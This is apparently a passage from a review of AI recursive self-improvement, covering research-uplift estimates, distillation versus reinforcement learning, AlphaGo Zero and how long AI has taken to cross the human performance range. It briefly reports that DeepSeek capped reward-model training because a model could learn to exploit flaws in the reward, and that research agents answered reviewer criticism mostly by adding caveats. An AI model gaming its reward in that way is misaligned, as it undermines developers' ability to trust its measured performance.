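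Benthall argues that a system cannot get much better at prediction by changing only itself. Its calculations can become no more accurate than perfect, and the hardware limits their speed. It has no intelligent way to choose better starting assumptions without evidence, and new evidence has to come from outside the system. The existence of these limits doesn't show that today's systems are near them. The eighteen-fold saving in image recognition came entirely from better software. Benthall's point about data is more serious for language models, because much of their progress has come from better training text. AI systems can help to filter text and design training exercises, but they cannot work out the results of experiments that nobody has run.

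Eth and Davidson discuss two obstacles. A fixed stock of computers limits how many experiments can run at once, and training a new model can take months. They reply that better algorithms also reduce the computing power that experiments and training runs need, so both could keep getting faster. That reply is weaker if the best algorithms help only when developers have more computing power, as the comparison of transformers with LSTMs suggests. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives an extreme example in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing power used for training. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms add nothing until developers get more computers. But perhaps researchers found algorithms that need more computing power because their supply of it was growing, and would have found others on fixed hardware.

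### How much AI has sped up research so far

While models were weak, there was little research uplift to measure. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's staff wrote all their own code and documents from 2021 to 2023. They then began copying short pieces of code from chatbots, and from 2025 they used agents that could write and edit whole files.

The benefit was still doubtful in 2025. In a trial METR published that July, AI tools made experienced open-source developers less productive. Later estimates are higher, but most come from people judging their own productivity. In April 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that the company's model Claude made them about four times as productive. In May, technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites both figures and says the fourfold one is very likely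 an overestimate.

Anthropic's own records show a larger change in how much code its staff produce. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that Claude writes 80% of the company's code, up from less than 5% before the preview release of its coding agent, and code output per person has grown eightfold. But code output can grow much faster than research progress. If writing code took 30% of a researcher's time and 80% of that work became instantaneous, research would be only 1.3 times as fast.

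In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Willison (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on AI rises from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. He guesses that the steepest part of the rise began when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. The spending suggests that researchers find the agents useful, but it doesn't measure what the research produces.

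In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two papers that outside researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, extra computing power for experiments and full web access to produce a paper good enough for such a conference. The researchers who had written the original paper then graded the agent's paper.

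The agents did all the engineering without help, but both papers were clear rejections, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed approaches much like those of the original researchers, then rejected them based on small or artificial datasets. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. They had AI reviewers check their drafts dozens of times. The reviewers never recommended acceptance and raised many of the problems that the human experts later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

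Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders, who knew that an AI had written them, may have preferred their own approach. Repeating one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and a different scaffold produced a similar result, so a poor scaffold is unlikely to explain it. However, stronger models have appeared since. Kirgis and colleagues also list several studies in which agents beat human experts at research tasks that a program can score, such as speeding up the training of a small language model. Agents seem to have taken over many of the tasks that can be checked automatically, leaving people to decide what is worth testing and when to give up on an idea.

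Anthropic tried to measure this division of labour in its own research. In September 2026 it reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. It also found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress. These findings are compatible, because even if that 26% of the work took no time at all, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. Doubling the pace would require half the work to take no time. The figures are Anthropic's own, and its own models made the ratings. In Ramez Naam's reading of OpenAI's records, the length of research task that OpenAI's systems could complete grew much more slowly than forecasts implied, which is also a reason for caution.

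*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (September 2026 version) estimates how far the whole loop is from sustaining itself. It measures capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. On past evidence, gaining one point on the index takes roughly 15% more training compute or algorithms that are 15% more efficient. The paper also assumes that 15% more research effort eventually makes algorithms 15% more efficient. So if a one-point gain raises research effort by 15%, it eventually leads to another one-point gain, and the loop just sustains itself.

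Their estimate of the actual figure is 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers. A fourfold gain in productivity spread over 16 points is about 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have taken roughly a tenfold gain. In Turing's terms, the system is subcritical, because each point of improvement leads to only about 0.6 of a further point. Using the gains in METR's survey would lower the figure to 2% to 4%.

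The comparison depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve. The economists assume a threefold gain in efficiency per year, matched by threefold growth in research effort. If the true gain is tenfold, which is Anson Ho's best guess, the threshold falls to about 7%, which the 9% estimate already exceeds. If the gain is 2.5-fold, a figure the paper cites for pretraining the largest models, the threshold rises to about 18%. Two of the economists, writing for METR (2026), call the calibration very loose and say they cannot rule out a substantial acceleration.

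The benefit per point has probably grown as systems have become more capable. The paper observes that the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. GPT-2 could not do any useful part of a researcher's job, so making it somewhat better did not speed up work on GPT-3. The 9% average may therefore be too low for the latest models, and a forecaster who had measured this effect in 2019 would have found almost nothing.

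### Revenue as a source of effort

A system can also contribute to its own improvement by earning money. If customers pay for it, its developer can hire more people and buy more computers, even if the system does no research.

Weak systems usually earn little money. AI researchers worked on 1-MIPS machines for so long partly because they lacked money, and the US government cut its support for machine translation after a critical report in 1966.

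AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, according to an Epoch AI estimate in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* reports that the world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022, or more than tripled every year. Most of the money for this still comes from investors who expect later profits, rather than from revenue. Scaling laws encouraged them by making the benefits of more computing power look predictable. A system that earns very little can therefore attract a lot of effort if people expect its successors to earn much more.

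The loop in which income from AI pays for more computing power has its own threshold. Suppose a company's spending on computing power grows in line with its income. Since each point on Epoch's index takes roughly 15% more computing power, the loop would sustain itself if each point also raised income by about 15%, even with no automated research. Nobody has a good estimate of the actual increase, but for the economy as a whole it is probably much lower so far. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that the economists cite, nine in ten said that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years.

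A company can grow quickly for a while even if the economy does not, but its spending cannot triple every year for long without becoming large relative to the economy's total income. Construction is another limit. In the United States, local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

Staff and computing power have both grown severalfold since 2022, so faster progress since then would not show that today's models are easier to improve than the earlier, weak ones.

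## What human examples and stronger teachers make easier

Besides staff and computing power, a system that is worse than people at a task can get help from people who do it well. It can copy them, and they can judge which of its answers are good. It can also copy a stronger system if somebody has already built one. A system near the top of the human range has few people left to learn from, and one above that range has none. So there is a good argument that weak systems should be easier to improve, and that progress should slow near human level as the teachers run out.

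### Learning from what people have written

Language models start by imitating people, since pretraining mostly consists of predicting text that people wrote. Imitation avoids the problem of zero rewards. A model that gets each step of a 20-step solution right half the time will almost never complete it alone, but if a person writes out the solution, the model has a correct example of every step to learn from. Its loss is about 0.69 per step, or 14 for the whole solution, and training starts to reduce this with the first example.

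Developers need many examples, because a system that has memorised one solution has not learned to solve similar problems. Examples are often easy to find for a weak system. A chess program rated 800 can learn from nearly any recorded game, because almost all the players were better than it is. A program rated 2800 can learn only from the games of a few grandmasters, and even those include mistakes it should not copy.

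### Go with and without human games

The board game Go is a good test of how much human examples help. The AI company DeepMind built AlphaGo by first training a neural network to predict human experts' moves, then improving it through reinforcement learning on games against itself. The final program combined its networks with a search through possible future moves. In March 2016, one version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles.

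DeepMind then built AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games. It began with random moves and played only against itself, as Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. For each move, it ran 1,600 simulated continuations, which usually led to a better choice than the network would have made alone. Training then adjusted the network to match the search's choices and to predict the winner. The improved network made the search stronger, and the cycle repeated.

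AlphaGo Zero had two advantages that are missing in most tasks. At every stage it had a stronger teacher, which was its own network with search added. It also always had rewards to learn from, because one side wins every game of Go, however badly both play.

After three hours of training, AlphaGo Zero played like a human beginner eager to capture stones. After 36 hours, it was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version 100 games to 0. Silver and colleagues also trained an identical network on human games. That network was better at first, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it within 24 hours.

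By this measure, human examples saved less than a day of training, although AlphaGo Zero played roughly 1.6 million games a day. They helped the researchers much more than a comparison of training times shows, because human examples can make up for not yet having a method that works without them. Two earlier programs that learned Go from self-play, NeuroGo and RLGO, reached only a weak amateur level. DeepMind beat Lee Sedol with a program that started from human games, over a year before it published a method that didn't need them.

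Starting from human games evidently did not keep AlphaGo Master at human level. It beat leading professionals 60–0, and its Elo rating was 4,858, compared with 3,739 for the version that beat Lee Sedol. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, credit AlphaGo Zero's strength to its being "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge", though Master used the same learning method and type of network.

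AlphaGo Zero reached a higher rating than Master (5,185) and won 89 of their 100 games. That may be because human games had steered Master towards human habits, but Master also used hand-designed descriptions of the board, so the match does not isolate the effect of the human games. Human examples probably limit a system that only imitates them, but they limit it much less if it goes on to learn from its own results.

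### People who mark the answers

People can often judge an answer they could not have produced, so ratings can remain useful after examples run out. In the usual method, raters see two answers to the same question and choose the better one. Developers train a separate reward model to predict these choices, then use its scores as the reward in reinforcement learning. This can help a weak model even if all its answers are bad, because raters can still pick the less bad one.

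Ratings lose value quickly once raters have trouble telling which answer is better. If each rater picks the better answer 90% of the time, the majority of three independent raters is right 97% of the time. If each is right 60% of the time, it takes about 90 raters to match that accuracy. At 55% it takes about 360, and at 50% no number is enough. Developers can switch to raters with more expertise, but they are scarce and expensive.

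Adding more raters does not help if they all make the same mistake. AlphaGo Zero came to prefer corner sequences that professionals had not known. If a panel of professionals had rated its moves, they might well have given some of these sequences low scores, and training on those scores would have made the program weaker.

Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, warn that human feedback may stop being informative as models approach human level in a field. They offer this as a reason to study self-improvement but do not measure the effect. The argument is sound for tasks where people must judge quality directly, but the level at which their ratings stop being informative depends on the task and the raters.

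### Where a program can check the answer

In mathematics and programming, a system can often keep improving without either kind of human help. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek trained one such model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model with 671 billion parameters. The reward depended only on whether the final answer was right and in the required format, so the model could reach the answer by any method that worked. Its score on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human competitor's score.

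DeepSeek argues that human solutions would have held R1-Zero back, partly because people tend to leave out the steps where they reflect on and check their work. But R1-Zero still had a lot of human help, because its base model was trained on web pages and books with plenty of mathematics and code. DeepSeek says this training enabled the model to produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. In this respect, R1-Zero is closer to AlphaGo Master, which also started from human data, than to AlphaGo Zero.

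Imitation also worked in DeepSeek's own experiments. The company trained the same base model on a few thousand examples of readable, conversational reasoning, and the model then scored 59.0% on the AIME. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 74.0%, and further training brought the finished model, DeepSeek-R1, to 79.8%. The examples provided most of the improvement.

DeepSeek had no reliable automatic check for writing and open-ended questions, so it used reward models. It limited them to the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final round of reinforcement learning, because with more steps the model could learn to exploit flaws in the reward. A lack of teachers may well slow progress beyond human level in writing, then, though it need not in mathematics and code. Even automatic checking requires enough hard problems, and people often have to provide these along with the right answers.

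### Learning from a stronger model

Another AI system is often the cheapest source of training examples. In distillation, developers train a weaker model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. DeepSeek trained smaller models from the Qwen and Llama families on 800,000 examples generated with DeepSeek-R1, and did not use reinforcement learning on these smaller models.

DeepSeek tested whether the smaller models could have done as well without a teacher. It trained Qwen2.5-32B, which has 32 billion parameters, with over 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and science problems, then compared it with the distilled version of the same model.

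| Share of problems solved (%) | Reinforcement learning | Distillation |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 47.0 | 72.6 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 91.6 | 94.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 55.0 | 62.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2 | 57.2 |

Distillation gave better results on every test. DeepSeek concludes that training small models by reinforcement learning alone takes enormous computing power and may still not match distillation. Its early attempts to do this with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters brought no meaningful gain on the AIME. Size was not the only obstacle, since reinforcement learning did work on another 7-billion-parameter model that specialised in mathematics. That model reached 22.3% on the AIME, compared with 7.9% for the standard instruction-tuned version.

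The advantage of distillation is sometimes smaller. According to *Scale or Reason?* (2025), the French company Mistral made a similar comparison with a 24-billion-parameter model and got average scores of 60.7 with distillation and 58.9 with reinforcement learning. That gap is 1.8 points, while DeepSeek's was 13. *Scale or Reason?* still calls distillation necessary for strong small models, but so small a gap hardly supports that claim.

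Distillation can also work with few examples. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-32B trained on fewer than 1,000 of DeepSeek-R1's solutions to old AIME problems outperformed three models that other groups had trained from the same model by reinforcement learning. About 15% of those solutions had wrong answers.

A teacher can supply methods that the student would not have found. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compared versions of a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model by giving each many attempts per problem and counting the problems it solved at least once. The distilled version consistently solved more problems than the base model, however many attempts they had. The paper argues that reinforcement learning, by contrast, does not take a model beyond what the base model can already do occasionally. That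 may be too strong as a general rule, but it is close to what Qi and colleagues found when models trained on their own verdicts.

### When the teacher is too advanced

A very weak student may be unable to learn from a very strong teacher. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, trained ten models on solutions to 7,500 mathematics problems. One teacher wrote long, reflective solutions, and another wrote short ones. The table gives the average scores of the six Qwen2.5 students on five mathematics tests.

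| Student's parameters | Trained on long solutions | Trained on short solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 14.8 | 19.5 |
| 1.5 billion | 27.0 | 34.2 |
| 3 billion | 40.3 | 43.4 |
| 7 billion | 48.9 | 47.2 |
| 14 billion | 59.2 | 54.3 |
| 32 billion | 73.0 | 59.3 |

The three smallest models learned more from the short solutions, and the others learned more from the long ones. The four Llama students showed the same pattern. The teacher's size mattered less. The 0.5-billion-parameter student scored higher with a 3-billion-parameter teacher than with a 72-billion-parameter one (20.4 versus 16.9), but the 3-billion-parameter student did about equally well with either. *From Solver Trajectories to Teaching Trajectories* (2026) suggests that strong models can be poor teachers because developers train them to solve problems, not to explain solutions in a way that a small model can learn from.

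No fixed size makes a model too small to learn from a strong teacher. DeepSeek's distilled model with only 1.5 billion parameters scored 28.9% on the AIME, about three times the score of OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o. DeepSeek used over a hundred times as many examples as Li and colleagues did, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. Prior knowledge probably matters too, because Li and colleagues found that long solutions disadvantaged small models less if the models already specialised in mathematics.

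Simpler training examples can also help. When Li and colleagues gave the 3-billion-parameter model one long solution for every four short ones, it scored 45.9, better than with either kind alone. *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (2026) cites similar attempts to match the teaching to the student, including training that moves from short, easy solutions to long, hard ones. A weak student may need more careful teaching, but suitable teachers are easy to find because many models are slightly better than it is.

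In *Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, Deng, Hsu and colleagues (2025) looked for a way to use a strong teacher's solutions on problems that the student almost never solves. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,000 very hard questions with solutions by DeepSeek-R1. Plain imitation lowered the model's average score on four competition mathematics tests from 24.6 to 16.6, while ordinary reinforcement learning left it almost unchanged at 24.5.

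Their own method breaks each solution into steps. The model sees the problem and the expert's steps so far, reasons in its own words, then writes the next step. The reward is

R = 2M / T

where T is the combined length of the model's step and the expert's, and M is the length of the text that matches. If the expert's step has 40 characters, the model's has 60 and 30 of them match, the reward is 0.6. Like other forms of partial credit, this gives the training something to work with even when every attempt would have led to a wrong final answer.

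This raised the average to 27.6, and ordinary reinforcement learning afterwards raised it to 28.3. The gain is modest, and it depends on a filter that Deng and colleagues used to discard examples on which all the model's attempts earned about the same reward. Without this filter, the score was only 24.7. Ordinary reinforcement learning had a similar filter, so the comparison with it is fair. The method also needs solutions that divide neatly into steps, and a student that can already follow instructions well enough to produce sensible attempts.

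### Leading and following systems

How hard it is to improve a weak system therefore depends a lot on whether a stronger one already exists. A leading system is the best of its time at a task, so its developers have no better system to copy. A following system can learn from any system ahead of it, so it may be much easier to improve than a leading system of the same ability and size.

A leading system that is still below human level can partly make up for the lack of a stronger model by learning from human examples, but these don't always work as well. DeepSeek found that student models trained on a good teacher's outputs consistently did better than those trained on data from people. A teacher model can write out its reasoning for 800,000 problems on request. People rarely record their reasoning in such detail, and for many kinds of work nobody has recorded it at all.

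The claim that weak systems are hard to improve is most defensible for systems that have no stronger teacher, human or artificial, and seldom succeed on their own. AlphaGo Zero shows that the second condition is necessary. It had no teacher and started from random play, but it improved quickly because one side won each game it played against itself and its search kept finding better moves.

The claim fits leading systems better than following ones, though the two can be hard to separate. DeepSeek reports that the web pages in its base model's training text contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so even R1-Zero may have learned indirectly from a competitor. A developer can also distil its own large model into a smaller one, and so pay for both the leader and the follower.

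Forecasters who estimate difficulty from follower systems will therefore underestimate it for leading ones. The effort of distilling DeepSeek-R1 into Qwen2.5-32B does not include the effort of building DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek thinks that going beyond human intelligence may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning, however well distillation works. The time that the best system of each period took to pass a given human level is better evidence of how hard that level was to reach.

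## How long AI took below, within and above the human range

Records of each period's best AI systems go back to the 1950s. For each of six tasks, AI Impacts dated the first attempt, the first program to match a human beginner, and the first to match or beat the best humans. The table shows how long each stage lasted by AI Impacts' definitions.

| Task | Beginner level | Top level | Years below | Years within | Years above |
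|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Elo rating of 800 (1957) | Rating above any person's (2006) | about 0 | about 49 | about 11 |
| Go | 30 kyu, a beginner's rank (before 1987) | Beats the top-ranked player (2017) | 0–19 | over 30 | 3 |
| English draughts | Beats novices (about 1956) | Draws with the world champion (1994) | about 4 | about 38 | 13 |
| StarCraft | Beats a new player (1998) | Beats a strong professional (2018) | about 0 | about 21 | over 2 |
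| ImageNet | Median of five untrained people (2012) | Best trained annotator (2015) | over 14 | 3 | 5 |
| Diabetic retinopathy | None given | Individual eye specialists (2016) | unknown | about 20, from just below expert level | none given |

In the games, AI spent most of the years getting from beginner to champion level. But in image recognition, it spent over 14 years below the level of the untrained people and only 3 years between their level and the trained annotator's.

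Part of this contrast exists because "beginner" meant different things in the two tasks. A chess beginner has only just learned the rules, whereas the untrained people who labelled photographs had been recognising objects all their lives and were unfamiliar only with finer categories, such as breeds of dog. If AI Impacts had used small children as its beginners, programs would have entered the human range earlier and spent longer inside it.

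Standards for the top level also vary. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, but one match does not show which player is stronger overall, so AI Impacts chose 2006, when the program Rybka was rated 2902. Using Deep Blue's win instead would shorten chess programs' time within the human range to 40 years. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) uses 2017, when AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie. *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020), on a fast-moving computer war game, uses a lower standard, a win over a professional who seems to have come 13th in that year's championship circuit.

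Some of the early dates rest on very little evidence. For StarCraft, Korzekwa relied on private conversations with people who write programs that play the game. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* puts Arthur Samuel's program at beginner level by about 1956, partly because IBM's share price reportedly rose by 15 points when the company showed the program to shareholders. By 1962 the program had beaten a man who later became state champion of Connecticut, so it was certainly past beginner level.

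The last column mostly reflects when AI Impacts stopped counting, in 2020. The exception is draughts, which researchers solved in 2007 by showing that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. For chess, the group's summary gives 11 years, but its dates, 2006 and 2020, are 14 years apart. Measured by Elo rating, chess programs did not improve more slowly after they passed the best people. The best rating rose from 2902 to 3558 over those 14 years, or 47 points a year, compared with 43 points a year between 1957 and 2006.

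Diabetic retinopathy, damage that diabetes does to the back of the eye, is the hardest case to interpret. Johnson writes in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* that programs took around ten years to go from just below expert level to slightly above it, but the dates given, 1996 and 2016, are twenty years apart. The 1996 program caught 88.4% of diseased cases and correctly cleared 83.5% of healthy ones, while eye specialists averaged 82% and 95%. Programs from 2007, 2013 and 2016 cleared a smaller share of healthy cases than the 1996 program, though on different sets of images. In late 2016, Google's program caught 97.5% of diseased cases and cleared 93.4% of healthy ones.

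Results on one set of images may not carry over to another. Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy* cites a comparison of seven programs on images from 23,724 American veterans. The programs detected between 51% and 86% of cases, and most did no better than human graders.

Two further tasks suggest that the split is not simply between games and everything else. For limit Texas hold 'em, a form of poker, *AI Performance on Human Tasks* reports more than 14 years from the first serious program to above-average play, and another 18 to a program nobody could beat. For summarising text, it reports more than 47 years to beginner level and 14 from there to average. But beginner level means picking out existing sentences, while average level means writing new ones, so the two figures describe different tasks.

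### Yudkowsky's picture and Grace's data

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks that almost all of the distance on a scale of intelligence from a mouse to Einstein lies below the ordinary person. He considers the step from an ordinary person to Einstein tiny, because human brains are nearly identical to one another compared with those of other animals. In his view, people wrongly imagine roughly equal steps from a mouse to a chimpanzee, from a chimpanzee to an ordinary person, and from an ordinary person to Einstein.

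Forecasters who extrapolate from equal steps will expect decades of warning. *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, a Slate Star Codex blog post by Scott Alexander, gives an example of how they could be wrong. If AI matches a mouse in 2020 and a chimpanzee in 2030, it might match an ordinary person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein the next day.

The progress of Go programs had once convinced Alexander that the picture was right. In 1997 the best program beat an 11-year-old only with a large handicap in its favour. In September 2015 no program had yet beaten a professional without a handicap, but six months later AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol.

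In *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* (2015), Katja Grace of AI Impacts drew the opposite conclusion from a longer record. Chess programs spent about four decades beating increasingly good players, and backgammon programs spent about two. Go programs had also improved gradually before AlphaGo. Grace inferred that general AI would probably take some time to get from the least skilled paid work to AI research, because combining many slowly improving skills should not make overall ability rise much faster.

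The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Yudkowsky describes how much a mind has to change to get from one level to the next, while Grace counted years. Years measure the size of that change only if researchers make changes at a steady rate. Grace's data do show that forecasters cannot assume AI will cross the human range quickly just because human brains are alike.

### Why the human range might be wide

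Alexander considered several explanations for why machines have progressed slowly even though human brains are similar to one another. Machines are not equally good at chess, vision and driving.

One explanation, from AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence*, is that people differ in ability because of harmful mutations, even though their brains share a design. New mutations arise in every generation, and natural selection removes them only gradually. AI Impacts compares a mutation to breaking a random part of a machine. The break makes the machine worse, but that does not mean the machine was easy to design or that adding a random part would improve it. A small physical difference between two people can therefore correspond to a lot of engineering work.

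This is a good reason not to infer from the similarity of human brains that AI will cross the human range quickly, but it does not predict a slow crossing. It also does not fit the tasks very well. Much of the gap between a chess beginner and a grandmaster comes from practice. On ImageNet, the trained annotator, who had practised on a few hundred images, made about a quarter as many mistakes as the median untrained person. Many of the worst drivers drive badly because they are inexperienced or drunk. Alexander also objected that mutations do not explain the much larger gap between mice and people.

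A more promising idea is that human brains are not built for some of the tasks. Alexander imagines a girl whose parents have locked her powerful computer so that it runs only Minecraft. She can build a calculator out of Minecraft blocks, but it will be extremely slow. A beginner at chess may likewise be using a brain that evolved for other purposes to imitate a chess computer, while a master has learned to use more of the brain's power.

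That would explain why the first complete chess program was already as good as a beginner. It also fits vision, where evolution has equipped people so well that even the untrained were hard to match. Alexander thought that driving was a counterexample, but it is a weak one. Driving depends on recognising objects and moving around them, which brains do well, yet in 2017 he had the impression that self-driving cars were stuck between the worst and the best human drivers. That is only an impression, and the worst drivers include drunk ones, whose accidents are poor evidence of how well a sober brain suits the task.

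Machines may also be far above people at some parts of a task and far below them at others, so their overall performance falls within the human range. Suppose a task needs ten skills, and programs take a year to cross the human range in each but start on a new skill only every four years. Crossing the range for the whole task then takes 37 years. Yudkowsky could therefore be right that AI crosses the human range quickly in each skill, even if Grace is right that it crosses slowly in the task as a whole.

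This explanation has some support on all three tasks. After Deep Blue's win, people could still exploit particular weaknesses in chess programs, and a person and a program working together could beat either alone. Alexander thought self-driving cars had better reflexes than people but coped worse with ice or animals on the road. On ImageNet, people tended to confuse similar dog breeds or forget that a category existed, according to the researchers whose program first beat the trained annotator. Their program made its mistakes on images that required context or abstract understanding.

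How an AI compares with human StarCraft players depends heavily on which skills are counted. DeepMind's program AlphaStar could control the game faster and more precisely than any person, and *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (Korzekwa, 2019) largely accepts the complaint that it won because of this advantage. DeepMind later limited the program to 22 actions in five seconds and made it move the camera as people do. It still outperformed 99.8% of players, according to Gamepressure's *AI Among Top StarCraft 2 Players*, though this is a weaker result than beating the best players.

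Alexander found it surprising that such uneven abilities so often average out within the human range. One of his readers plausibly suggested that people hold contests only where both sides have a chance, so they don't match a person against a computer at filling in spreadsheets or charming voters.

Alexander's last possible explanation is that the human range is enormous. He invents a scale on which a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an ordinary person 100 and Einstein 200. If AI gets from zero to the chimpanzee in five years and continues at the same pace, it takes another 45 years to reach Einstein, and 37 of those years come after it passes the village idiot.

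Real measurements are ambiguous. On a measure that relates brain size to body size, mice score 0.5, chimpanzees 2.5 and people 7.5. The score rises fivefold from mouse to chimpanzee and only threefold from chimpanzee to person, but the second step is larger as a difference (5 points against 2). Progress on ImageNet likewise seemed to slow down or speed up depending on the units.

AI Impacts offers more direct evidence that people vary widely. The most productive scientists in a laboratory often produce at least ten times as much as the least productive. In one year of the Putnam, a university mathematics competition, a third of contestants scored zero while someone scored 100. The Putnam result is weak evidence, because a floor effect can hide differences among students just as it hides differences among weak AI systems.

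A wide human range fits the history of chess programs, but it doesn't explain why ImageNet programs took only three years to go from the level of an untrained human to that of a trained one. Alexander also worried that if evolution made people vastly more intelligent than chimpanzees in a short time, intelligence may be easy to increase once the basic design exists.

### What calendar years leave out

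The AI Impacts timings don't account for the growth in effort. Chess programmers had far better hardware in 2006 than in 1957, and they could build on fifty years of other people's work. Grace estimated that each doubling of hardware made chess programs 30 to 60 Elo points stronger. By 1997 programs could explore ten million times as many move sequences as in 1956, which is about 23 doublings. If hardware alone had produced that increase, it would have accounted for 700 to 1,400 of the roughly 1,900 points that programs gained.

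Chess programs might have taken far longer to cross the human range if hardware had not improved, and much less time if the field had started with the hardware of 1997. The 49 years therefore reflect the growth of the computer industry as well as the difficulty of chess.

Grace also explained why general AI might cross the human range faster. Among people, brain size has a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of about 10% of the average, and a correlation of about one third with intelligence. Doubling a brain would add about 7 standard deviations in size, and so roughly 2 in intelligence, which she converted to 300 Elo points. At that rate, covering the 2,082 points between a chess beginner and the best human would take 7 doublings of brain size, compared with 35 to 69 doublings of hardware for chess programs gaining 30 to 60 points per doubling.

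Grace acknowledges that the calculation is very rough. People with larger brains may also have fewer harmful mutations or better health, so size alone may add less. But the comparison shows that the width of the human range depends on the method of improvement as well as the task.

AlphaGo Zero is an even clearer example. Go programs took over 30 years to get from beginner to champion, but AlphaGo Zero started from random moves and needed only 36 hours of training to surpass the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. The 36 hours don't include the years DeepMind spent finding the method or the decades of hardware development before that. But once researchers have a method that works throughout the human range, a system can cross that range almost at once.

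The starting dates are partly arbitrary too. The 14-year figure for image recognition counts from 1998, the year of LeNet, an early neural network for images. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* counts from the 2010 ImageNet contest, defines a beginner as someone with about twice the trained annotator's error rate, and gives a figure of three years. Frank Rosenblatt published papers on the perceptron, a simple neural network for recognising patterns, between 1958 and 1960. If the count starts with those papers, vision programs performed worse than untrained people for over fifty years.

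The choice of tasks creates another bias. AI Impacts' *Range of human performance*, an index last changed in October 2022, lists only five such studies, four of them on games. Researchers chose games partly because programs could play them. If machines are still below the human range at a task, the time they spend below it has no end date yet, so the task gets left out. A table of completed crossings will therefore understate the average time below human level.

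Measuring in computing power avoids some of these problems. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, uses "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as if they were extra computing power. Its paper *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* estimates that a tenfold increase improves a model by a little over one standard deviation of ability among people in a profession. The estimate is based partly on exams. GPT-4, which had perhaps 10 to 30 times as much effective compute as GPT-3.5, beat it by 1.2 standard deviations on the entrance test for American law schools and by 0.5 on the SAT, a test for college applicants.

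In a profession of two million people, the best person is about 5 standard deviations above the median. If a model gains 1.2 standard deviations with each tenfold increase in effective compute, it would need roughly 15,000 times as much to go from the median to the best. Redwood Research puts current growth in effective compute at about 15-fold a year, so this would take about three and a half years. The organisation says its estimate is highly uncertain, and it expects progress near the top of the range to be slower than this method predicts, because AI has taken longer to cross the range in the past.

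### Have language models crossed the range in months?

Competition mathematics is the best recent case, because people and models take the same tests. In May 2024 OpenAI released GPT-4o, which solved about a tenth of the problems on that year's AIME, fewer than the average human competitor. By January 2025 DeepSeek-R1-Zero scored well above that average. In July 2025 Gemini Deep Think reached the gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. So in about 14 months the leading models went from below the level of a fairly strong school student to that of the best school students in the world.

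This was only part of the human range. Language models had already progressed through easier school mathematics, and professional mathematicians solve problems of a different kind. Two of the scores also come from one test and the third from another. Even so, chess programs took decades to cross a comparable part of the human range in chess.

ARC-AGI-3 is a second, less complete case. The best like-for-like score rose from near zero to 62.7% between April and September 2026. People can solve every environment, but that does not show how a weak or average player would score, so it is hard to say when the models entered the human range. It is also unclear whether they have risen above it, since GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score depended on a different harness.

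These short crossings result partly from how people design tests. Designers look for tasks that people can do and current models can't, so a test often appears shortly before models become able to do it. Measurement then starts near the end of the long period below human level. *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962) mentioned programs that could prove elementary theorems in geometry. Counting from those programs, AI took over sixty years to match the average AIME competitor and then only months to reach a gold medal. This is much closer to Yudkowsky's picture than chess is.

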